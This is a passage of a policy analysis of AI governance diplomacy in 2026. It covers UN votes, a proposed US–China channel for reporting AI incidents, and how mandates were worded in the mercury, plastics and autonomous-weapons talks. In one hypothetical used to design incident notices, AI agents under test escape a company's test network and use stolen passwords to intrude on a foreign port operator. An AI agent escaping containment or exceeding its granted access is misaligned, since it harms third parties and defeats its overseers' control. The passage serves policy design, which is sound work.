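| August 2025 | Creation of the panel and the Dialogue | No vote |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's members | 117–2, 2 abstentions |
| November 2026 | Russian draft supporting both bodies | 79–57, 47 abstentions |

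The table makes the fall in support for UN work on AI look larger than it is. Most of the states that voted no in November had accepted the panel and still do. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence another UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

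Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the West was trying to put off important decisions. That may be partly true, but it doesn't explain the hesitation elsewhere. Mexico voted in favour but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

### What different governments fear

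Some governments worry most about losing control of AI. On the day the panel published its brief, 22 countries, led by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The same declaration asked UN members to explore a new institution.

A government can worry about AI misuse without wanting international rules. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 apparently arose from a fear of misuse, but it was purely national. American delegates also see a danger in global rules. In 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one the year before. It said the text risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's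 *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Russia also voted no, so its support for a larger UN role doesn't extend to military AI.

Governments' support for human rights is a weaker guide to what they want. The Russian draft, which North Korea co-sponsored, requires states to respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life of an AI system. European governments tend to mean something more specific by human rights, such as the independent domestic oversight that the Council of Europe's convention requires.

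For many developing countries, the main danger is being left out. Cuba told the committee that they need a meaningful role in creating AI and in setting its rules. According to the Russian news site CNews, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, speaks of large powers that want to keep their technological lead through monopoly and "digital hegemony". The American order in June, which cut off foreign customers for more than two weeks, gave this fear some basis.

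Open-weight models create a conflict between preventing misuse and protecting countries' access to AI. The panel notes that a country can run such a model on its own computers, keep sensitive data at home and use it without the supplier being able to withdraw it. For the same reason, the developer can do almost nothing to stop misuse. A rule restricting open weights would make the models safer, but it would also make many countries more dependent on suppliers.

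More evidence about risk will not resolve that conflict, because both sides could accept the same facts and still disagree. The ozone treaty is a better precedent, since India and China joined after richer members agreed to pay. The panel mentions a possible equivalent, a Global Fund on AI that the Secretary-General has proposed. A state that expected help with computing power and skilled staff would have less reason to see safety rules as a way to hold it back.

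### Whether shared evidence has narrowed the differences

In 2023, before the talks on the Global Digital Compact, diplomats and experts held a series of UN briefings on particular subjects, one of them AI. A year later, all 193 members agreed to create the panel and the Dialogue. The briefings may have helped, but governments give up very little by agreeing to keep talking, and most of the arguments about access and control have continued.

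The panel has shown that scientists from rival countries can agree on a text. Its members include Americans, Chinese, a Russian and an Iranian, and they describe a broad consensus on sensitive questions such as concentration of power and loss of control. Its co-chairs present the report as a common baseline for governments everywhere, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. But two days after the brief appeared, the United States rejected global governance of AI in the Security Council, while China called for limits. The declaration by 22 countries isn't good evidence of the panel's influence, because governments must have negotiated most of it before the brief came out.

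The panel also depends on what others disclose. It could write about the Hugging Face incident because two companies published accounts and OpenAI let outsiders investigate. If a similar incident happened at a company that kept quiet, or in a military laboratory, the panel would have nothing to synthesise. The panel points out in the brief that no organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern, which is an argument for a duty to report them.

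Testing models together might do more than reading the same research, since the experts of 1958 agreed most easily where they had plenty of measurements. The United States, Britain, the EU, Singapore and others formed a network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and some of them have tested the same models together. In their first trial, small differences in method affected the results. China was not among the founding members. Scientists also meet in Singapore, where a conference in May 2026 led to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The paper lists research problems they agreed on, but the measurements have yet to be made.

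Governments could test whether expert briefings change minds. Diplomatic missions in New York could answer a short anonymous questionnaire, for example on how likely a serious loss of control is within five years and whether inspectors could detect a forbidden training run. The organisers would then randomly choose half of the missions to hear the experts first, and repeat the questionnaire with all the missions before briefing the rest. If the answers moved closer together only among the briefed missions, the briefing was probably the cause.

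Testing would need a similar check. American and Chinese institutes could separately test one open-weight model for the same dangerous skill and publish their scores on the same day. If the two scores were as close as scores from two American laboratories, rather than split by nationality like the formulas of 1959, negotiators would have a measurement they could write into a rule.

The consultations before the New York meeting will be a rougher sign, but one that is simpler to obtain. Governments could easily produce "common understandings" that list safety, development, human rights and access, with each paragraph meant to satisfy a different group. It would mean more if the United States and China both accepted wording that was awkward for them, such as a request that governments report incidents at their own companies.

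## The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have agreed to tell each other about AI incidents. Each government published its own one-sentence version of the agreement in September 2026, but neither has published what counts as an incident, who would send a warning or how soon.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and they met only once. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political officials, so the conversation drifted to politics and trade. By contrast,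 *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, describes the channel, including the American side, as staffed by generalists, and gives this as the main reason it did not survive the change of president.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed, without a formal agreement, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander think each side would have done this anyway, and that the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. By Downs and colleagues' measure, this was very shallow cooperation.

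According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the return to talks began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that the company would not release the model publicly. Donald Trump visited Beijing in May. China's foreign ministry then confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef and poultry but does not mention AI.

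On 20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to AP's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) gave the subject one sentence and did not mention the proposal. Xi visited the White House four days later, and both governments then published what they had agreed.

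The American and Chinese texts nearly match. The American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text, item seven of eight in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout and puts the next exchange in November, not by November.

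The White House said both leaders had agreed to the new term, "super intelligence". Beijing said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Using different terms does no harm in a promise to talk, and Washington seems to mean the same technology by both. But it could cause trouble in the definition of an incident, because officials would have to know whether a fault in an ordinary image-recognition system was a "super intelligence" incident.

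The American text does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, and neither does the Chinese text. In a November speech, Bessent said that the channel would let either side warn the other promptly, and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

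Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The account does not mention the channel.

Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed in Shenzhen on human involvement in military decisions. The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent's remarks, transcribed by Frudd (2026) in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, contain more than one version of the rule. In one, humans are involved in "any military decisions". In another, only a "major military operation" needs a human. A system that chose for itself which drones to shoot down would break the broad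 rule but might satisfy the narrow one. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

| Meeting | What governments wrote | What officials only said |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | China: the leaders agreed to an AI dialogue. United States: nothing on AI | Bessent: a "protocol" to keep models away from non-state actors |
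| Washington, September 2026 | Both: a dialogue and an incident channel | |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | China: coordinate on AI safety risks, keep AI under human control | Trump: some "joint guardrails". Bessent: humans involved in military decisions |

### Two older channels

Journalists have compared the new channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was a telegraph line. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans took about twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. The two governments signed a memorandum in June 1963 to set up the line, which ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Each side wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk of a hurried interpreter making a mistake.

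The memorandum reserved the line for emergencies and let the leaders decide everything else about its use. They first used it during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft leaving an American carrier were going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war.

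The two sides were not obliged to use the line until 1971, eight years after it opened. In an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could start a war. Each also promised to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, and interference with those systems, if they created the same danger, so the duty covered incidents a side had only detected as well as those it had caused.

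The other precedent went much faster. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at a nuclear plant in Sweden, and that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, Moscow announced the accident in a few sentences. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September, five months to the day after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later. It helped that the drafters could start from voluntary guidelines the IAEA had published the year before.

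| | Hotline and 1971 agreement | 1986 convention | US–China channel, as published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What calls for a notice | A nuclear incident, or a strange signal on warning systems, that could start a war | A radioactive release that may cross a border and endanger another state | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents", undefined |
| Who receives it | The other government | States that may be affected, and the IAEA | The other government |
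| How soon | Immediately | Forthwith | Not stated |
| Contents | Not specified | Time, place, cause, size of the release, weather, protective steps | Not stated |
| Secrets | Encrypted line | The sender can mark information confidential | Not stated |

The United States and China both belong to the 1986 convention, so each has already accepted this kind of duty towards the other. But the convention leaves notice of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary and sets no penalty for failing to report. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. Later research pointed to the southern Urals, but Russia denied it was the source, and no state ever sent a notice.

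An AI incident is easier to hide than a reactor accident because it releases no radioactive cloud that neighbouring countries can detect. But an incident that reaches computers in the other country leaves traces there, so governments are more likely to keep a promise to report such incidents.

### What a notice would have to contain

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) proposes that the two countries communicate about major safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, serious AI-enabled cyber events, failures that affect critical infrastructure, and software vulnerabilities. Xiao is deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The list is a good start on defining an incident, but "unexpected behaviour" is too broad, because it happens every day in any laboratory that tests models.

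The two sides could not easily use a capability threshold either. An American executive order of June 2026 created a benchmark for deciding which models need government attention, but it mainly covers cyber abilities and is classified. The 1986 drafters defined an accident by its effects, and the same approach would suit AI. Each country would have to notify the other when an AI system has entered, or may enter, computers in the other country, or has done something the other could mistake for an attack. This rule would not cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face unless it spread to China, so the channel would also need a voluntary category for incidents worth knowing about.

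Xiao suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and building a crisis mechanism from there. The contacts have to be on duty at all hours, as the 1986 convention requires of its own contacts. The State Department has run a round-the-clock office for notices to and from Moscow since 1988. The contacts also need information to pass on, so each government would first have to require its companies to report incidents to it.

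A requirement to report an incident "immediately" leaves room for argument about when the time limit starts. If it starts when the government learns of the incident, a company that is late in telling its government also delays the notice to the other country.

**The fields of a notice.** These should help the other side to protect itself and to check that the notice is true.

To protect the sender's secrets, the receiving government should promise not to publish the notice and to share with its own companies only what they need to repair the damage. The sender should be free to leave out the model's design and weights.

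An incident notice should not count as an admission of legal fault, and the receiving government should not use it as grounds for sanctions. Otherwise lawyers would delay every notice. The protection should cover only the notice itself, so that a government could still act on evidence it found independently.

Suppose an American company is testing AI agents on port software one Saturday. At 14:00 UTC the agents escape the test network and use stolen passwords to enter the office computers of a port operator in Ningbo, China. The company notices at 20:00 and shuts the agents down. Chinese officials trace the intrusion to American IP addresses at 22:00. The company tells the US government at 23:00, and the American contact sends a notice at 02:00 on Sunday.

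| Field | The invented first notice |
| --- | --- |
| What happened | AI agents left a company's test network and entered a port operator's computers in Ningbo |
| When, and whether it continues | From 14:00 to 20:00 on Saturday. Copies elsewhere not ruled out |
| What it reached | Office computers. No sign that it reached crane controls |
| How to recognise it | Internet addresses, file names and the accounts used |
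| What to do | Reset the listed passwords, keep the logs |
| What is unknown | Why the agents left, whether they copied data |
| Next update | Within 24 hours |
| Contact | The duty officer's name and secure line |

For four hours, Chinese officials knew of an apparent American attack but had no explanation. If the rule had allowed 24 hours from the time the US government learned of the incident, that gap could have lasted 25 hours. A first notice within three hours, followed by a fuller one, seems a better rule. Beijing should also be able to ask at 22:00 whether the Americans know anything, much as the 1971 agreement covered strange signals as well as accidents. The notice omits the model's name and the flaw that let the agents escape, but it includes the passwords they stole, because the port cannot repair the damage without them.

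Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe it. Suppose that before any notice they think there is a 30 percent chance that the intrusion was an accident. They also expect the United States to send a notice in 90 percent of real accidents, and to send a false one as cover for 20 percent of deliberate attacks. After receiving the notice, the chance that it was an accident is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41, or about 66 percent.

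That is better than 30 percent but not very reassuring. If the details are specific enough to check, so that only 2 percent of attacks would come with a false notice, the figure rises to 95 percent. If no notice comes, it falls to about 5 percent. Once a channel exists and usually works, silence suggests an attack, so each government has reason to use the channel promptly and to worry about a contact missing a call.

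### Exchange or commitments

MacCarthy and Schonander want the talks to remain a regular exchange among specialists on a short list of shared risks, such as cyberattacks, help with weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. Each side would explain how it tests models and reduces those risks, without trading concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls, open-weight models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda because any of these would turn the exchange into a bargain, and they think the two governments do not yet trust each other enough for that.

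Some proposals go beyond a channel for incidents. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who favours agreements that would somewhat constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities. They also cite the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who suggests that the two governments define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation and model theft. Xiao proposes voluntary lists of cyber activities that both governments would treat as unacceptable and infrastructure that neither would target.

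The case for commitments is that governments can ignore what they learn from an exchange of good practice. The spoken agreement in Shenzhen is an example of what goes wrong when a commitment isn't written down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. The agreement does not rule this out, because an officer who approves every recommendation in two seconds is still "involved".

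The main argument against moving to commitments now is that neither side could check them. Baker and colleagues think a state could probably evade today's equipment for monitoring computation, and a promise about red lines in cyber operations would be even harder to verify. Incident notices are easier to check because the victim can compare a notice with its own logs. Even MacCarthy and Schonander would accept a commitment to make contact about urgent events outside scheduled meetings. The two countries could therefore commit to incident notices first, without waiting for the other commitments.

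American officials may resist even that. Stan reports that when the September agreement came out, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's foreign ministry called the same dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A definition and a deadline that apply only between the two governments should be easier for Washington to accept than anything that looks like a first draft of rules for other countries.

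### Whether the channel will last

The Center for China Analysis thinks bureaucracy may be a more immediate obstacle than mistrust. In both countries, the people with the expertise to evaluate frontier models are not the people with the power to make decisions. The main US evaluators work at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which cannot stop a release and tests models only by voluntary agreement with the companies. The White House forced out CAISI's new director in April 2026, four days into the job, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publishing its evaluations.

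Bessent runs the talks from the Treasury, which has a small staff and little experience with AI. The National Security Agency has expertise and influence, but it would be an awkward partner for Beijing because it gathers intelligence and conducts cyber operations. The Energy Department's nuclear security arm has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024. The Center for China Analysis suggests that preventing the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may be the easiest early subject, since neither government wants third parties to have them. Cybersecurity is harder because Washington accuses China of cyber operations against American infrastructure.

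China divides responsibility for AI among its internet regulator, its industry and science ministries, its security services and its armed forces, and no body has clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. Xiao, writing from Beijing, describes the same split between expertise and authority in both countries and adds that China has not publicly set out an agenda for the dialogue.

Staffing can improve, but politics may do the dialogue more damage. Xiao recommends that governments avoid new technology restrictions just before a meeting. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, and that two Chinese ministries objected. The summit went ahead anyway, which is a slightly encouraging sign for the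 dialogue.

The military hotline between the two countries is a worse sign. Beijing suspended it in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries agreed to restore the hotline in November 2023, but used it little after that, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Military officials from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to work on a new arrangement, but have announced no details.

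An AI channel would be most useful in the kind of crisis in which Beijing has cut off contact before. Keeping it separate from the military hotline might help, since neither side would then have to suspend the AI channel to protest about Taiwan. Regular use would help more. Operators on the Washington–Moscow hotline sent test messages every hour to find faults before anyone needed the line. American and Chinese duty officers could exchange reports of an invented incident every month and time the replies. A missed drill would be an early warning that the channel was lapsing, as the Geneva talks did after 2024.

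## Mandates on mercury, plastics and autonomous weapons

The American and Chinese texts of September 2026 promise a dialogue on AI but don't specify what it should produce. When a hundred or more governments start talks, they usually settle that first, in a mandate, and they fight over its wording because it limits what anyone can demand later. Most of the disputes concern five points: the verb (whether states will discuss, review or negotiate), the subject, the legal form of the result, the decision rule and the deadline. Governments have argued over all five in the UNEP talks on mercury and plastics, and in talks on autonomous weapons under an arms treaty. Only the mercury talks have led to a treaty.

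### Mercury: the legal form came last

Mercury from burning coal and from small-scale gold mining can travel around the world in the air. It builds up in fish and damages the nervous system, especially in unborn children. In February 2001 UNEP's Governing Council, a body of 58 governments, asked for a global assessment of mercury. The assessment, published in December 2002, found that mercury was settling out of the air at 1.5 to 3 times the pre-industrial rate. Two months later the Council accepted that the evidence justified more international action.

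Norway, Switzerland and the EU favoured a treaty, while the United States preferred voluntary partnerships between governments, companies and campaign groups. China and India also resisted binding limits. In 2005 the Council backed partnerships.

In February 2007 the Council acknowledged that existing efforts were not enough and set up a working group to "review and assess" stronger voluntary measures and new or existing legal instruments. The group had to report in time for the Council's meeting in early 2009. Governments had to compare a treaty with the alternatives, without having to concede that one was needed. The Council also listed the priorities, which included emissions, waste, mining, storage, and the use of mercury in products, so the group could work out what needed doing while its members still disagreed about whether to make it compulsory.

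It met in Bangkok in November 2007 and in Nairobi in October 2008. By the end, its members largely agreed on what a mercury programme should contain, and they gave the Council a choice between a new treaty and several voluntary arrangements.

The United States still preferred a voluntary arrangement in October 2008 but changed sides in February 2009, a month after Barack Obama became president. China and India then accepted a treaty too. The Council agreed to "the elaboration of a legally binding instrument" that could combine binding and voluntary approaches. It told a negotiating committee to "prepare" the text, starting in 2010 and finishing before the Council met in early 2013. The mandate listed what the treaty had to cover, including supply, trade, emissions, compliance and money for poorer countries.

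Washington accepted a treaty because of an election, not because of the exploratory stage. But the exploratory stage had settled the earlier arguments over whether the evidence was good enough and whether existing efforts were enough, and nobody seriously reopened them. It also gave the new administration a worked-out option. Without the working group, a sympathetic American government in 2009 would probably have had to begin by asking for a study.

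The committee finished on time, in January 2013, after five sessions. Governments adopted the treaty that October and named it after Minamata, the Japanese city where a chemical factory's mercury waste had poisoned thousands of people. The United States was the first country to join, and the treaty took effect in August 2017. Its strictness varies by subject, much as the mandate allowed. It bans new mercury mines and set a 2020 deadline for ending the manufacture of many products that contain mercury, but countries with a lot of small-scale gold mining write their own plans and set their own targets.

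### Plastics: a strong mandate that stalled

The plastics mandate looks stronger than the mercury one in several ways. Governments adopted it in March 2022 in the UN Environment Assembly, which had replaced the Governing Council and includes every UN member. They told a committee to "develop an international legally binding instrument on plastic pollution" that would address "the full life cycle of plastic". As in the mercury mandate, the instrument could include both binding and voluntary approaches. The committee began work later that year, "with the ambition" of finishing by the end of 2024.

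That wording settled the legal form but left three disputes open.

Governments disagree about where the life cycle of plastic begins, though nearly all agree that it ends with waste. Norway, Rwanda and their allies start with the production of raw plastic. Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran and other states that sell the oil and gas used to make plastic would start with product design. Both camps can quote the mandate, because it calls for sustainable production and then gives product design and waste management as examples of how to achieve it.

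If the treaty covers raw plastic, it could cap global production, which would limit a growing market for oil exporters. The mandate neither required a cap nor ruled one out.

Under the draft rules of procedure, the committee negotiating the plastics treaty had to seek consensus but could take a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Saudi Arabia, Russia, China, India and Brazil objected to the voting provision. The argument took up much of the first two days of a five-day session in Paris in 2023 and ended with a statement recording that members disagreed. Since then the committee has worked as though any substantial group could block a text.

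The committee faced all three disputes in Busan, South Korea, where it was supposed to finish in December 2024. More than a hundred countries supported a proposal, led by Panama, for a global target to reduce production. The oil exporters refused, nobody forced a vote, and the session ended without a treaty. The committee tried again in Geneva in August 2025. Its chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, offered a draft without any limit on production. Countries that wanted a limit rejected the draft as worthless, while several producers still found it too strong. A revised draft on the last night also failed to win agreement. The United States had signalled support for reducing production under Joe Biden and opposed it under Donald Trump, so this time a change of president hurt the talks.

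Vayas Valdivieso later resigned. The committee elected Julio Cordano of Chile to replace him at a one-day session in February 2026 and left the text for later. Missing the deadline had no legal effect because governments had stated it only as an ambition, and the committee still has its mandate.

The plastics talks broke down over production even though they aimed for a binding treaty. One reason may be that earlier work had given governments no shared view on production. An expert group had met four times between 2018 and 2020, but its subject was plastic litter and microplastics in the sea. The mercury working group, by contrast, had gone through supply, trade and emissions before anyone negotiated on them. The other likely reason is that plastic, unlike mercury, matters a great deal to the national income of some powerful states.

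Two-thirds of the committee could have voted to adopt a treaty with a production cap, but the United States, the Gulf states and China, the largest producer, could all have stayed out and gone on selling plastic. The members would then have needed something like the ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members, in a far bigger market.

### Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of verbs

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Governments discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. It restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols that each state can choose to join. The parties decide by consensus, and in practice a single objection can block any proposal.

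The mandates became more specific very slowly. In 2013 the parties called informal expert meetings "to discuss the questions" that the technology raised, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts then took over. The 2021 review conference, a meeting held every five years, gave the group its next significant mandate, which was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" over ten days of meetings (United Nations, 2022). Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) called the mandate vague and held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking anything stronger.

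In 2023 the parties told the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", wording repeated in United Nations (2025). Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* rightly calls this "a carefully crafted formula". Elements are only parts of a text. An instrument can be a treaty or a code of conduct, and the last four words make clear that the parties had not yet chosen between them. A government could work under this mandate until the end of 2026, when the group had to report, and still insist that it had never agreed to a treaty.

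The group produced a report in September 2026. It describes what counts as an autonomous weapon, affirms that obeying international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the changes that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on. The final version leaves out the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, and the predictability, reliability and traceability of systems. It also covers only the laws of war, whereas the earlier text referred to international law as a whole.

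Support for a treaty still grew. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the group's draft a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 such countries, including 70 parties to the convention, or 55 percent of its members. In October 2026 countries voted in New York for a resolution calling for negotiations, by 163 to 5 with 9 abstentions.

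### One week in Geneva

The seventh review conference opened on 16 November 2026 with a proposal from Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. A clear majority backed the proposal early in the week. About a dozen states wanted to finish the negotiations within a year, a deadline the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also supported.

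The United States offered a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument. Like Russia, it argues that the existing laws of war are enough. It proposed a voluntary code of conduct in 2021, to little effect, so its position has been fairly steady across administrations. Israel also opposed binding rules and joined the United States, Russia, Belarus and North Korea in voting against the October resolution, as The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports. China abstained, and a French researcher quoted in the article calls its position "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

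Russia objected even to the agenda. It wanted observers, above all the EU, confined to a single slot for speaking, and formal proceedings stopped before noon on the first day. Diplomats spent much of the week behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the text through its successive versions:

| When | Verb | What the talks would produce |
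| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the week | Negotiate | A legally binding protocol |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", not agreed | A protocol, or an "instrument or instruments", not agreed |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
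| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate, by consensus | An instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | Elaborate, by consensus | An instrument |

By two in the morning the supporters had given up the promise of a binding treaty, but Russia still reportedly refused the word "negotiate". Delegates heard that its team had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The supporters eventually gave up that word too. By about three, the prohibitions and restrictions were also gone from the text.

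"Elaborate" is not in itself a weak word, since governments used "elaboration" when they agreed to write the mercury treaty. But in that mandate it was followed by "legally binding instrument". In 2021, the parties to the weapons convention used "elaborate" for "possible measures". The mandate is stronger now because the group must write an instrument, whereas before it only had to consider measures or assemble elements. It has 2027 and 2028 to do so, and it will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The parties would have to accept that recommendation by consensus too.

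### Half full or half empty

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, called the mandate a "concrete result" (The News International, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*, 2026). He told reporters that the work would clarify which weapons the laws of war already prohibit and which states could regulate. He also confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The Swiss foreign ministry credits Peru with helping to broker the compromise and considers it progress that the main military powers agreed to write a text together, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026).

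Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, also spoke of a "significant achievement". She said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But she conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, and that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding deal that year.

Campaigners saw little in the deal. The coalition Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, spoke of "pushing the can down the road for two more years" in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). A campaigner quoted in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026) called it a "nothing burger". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

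The chair has an interest in calling his conference a success, and Løvold, who works for Lex International, wants governments to take the issue elsewhere. Løvold is partly right that Russia and the United States got what they had sought, since both keep a veto over any binding result. But Washington had asked for five years and a result that was non-binding from the start, and it accepted two years with that question left open. The mandate is an advance on the ten days of meetings agreed in 2021, but it falls far short of the seven states' proposal, which a clear majority had backed earlier in the week.

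Leaving the legal form until last might still cause trouble. The mercury working group also discussed content before form, but governments chose a treaty before drafting began, whereas the weapons experts have to draft without knowing whether their text will be binding. States that expect a voluntary code can agree to firm language at little risk and then refuse to make it binding, while states that want a treaty may accept weak language in the hope that their opponents will let it become law. The weapons experts could end up with a text that satisfies nobody, whether or not it is binding.

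### What the consensus rule does

Consensus has worked in this forum before. According to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), the parties agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995. They did so before armies had come to rely on such weapons. The consensus rule keeps the military powers in the negotiations, and a text they have accepted is more likely to change what they do. Limits on autonomous weapons agreed in 2028 would be worth more if Russia and the United States accepted them.

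Consensus among the convention's 128 parties is hard to reach. If each party had a 99 percent chance of accepting a given text, independently of the others, all 128 would accept it only about 28 percent of the time. At 95 percent, the chance falls to about one in 700, although a two-thirds vote would be almost certain to pass. States are not independent, since many follow an ally or a regional group. If there were effectively a dozen separate decision-makers, each at 95 percent, the chance of consensus would be 54 percent. Even then, the text would have to suit the least willing of them, which would know it could block agreement.

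That helps to explain why growing support changed so little. Human Rights Watch listed 40 countries in favour of new law at the end of 2021, and Human Rights Watch (2025) put the number behind a negotiated treaty at more than 120. These campaigners' counts are not strictly comparable, but the upward trend is clear enough. Over the same years, the mandate moved only from "measures" to "elements".

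The rule also lets a state block business unrelated to the treaty it dislikes. On 12 and 13 November 2026, just before the review conference, two annual meetings on mines, booby traps and unexploded munitions ended without adopting their agendas. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU*, traces this to Russia's demand that observers speak only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". Under that condition, any state could have ended the observers' whole slot by complaining. Russia objected to the EU using its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Ireland replied that the condition amounted to a veto over what observers could say, and even the United States opposed it.

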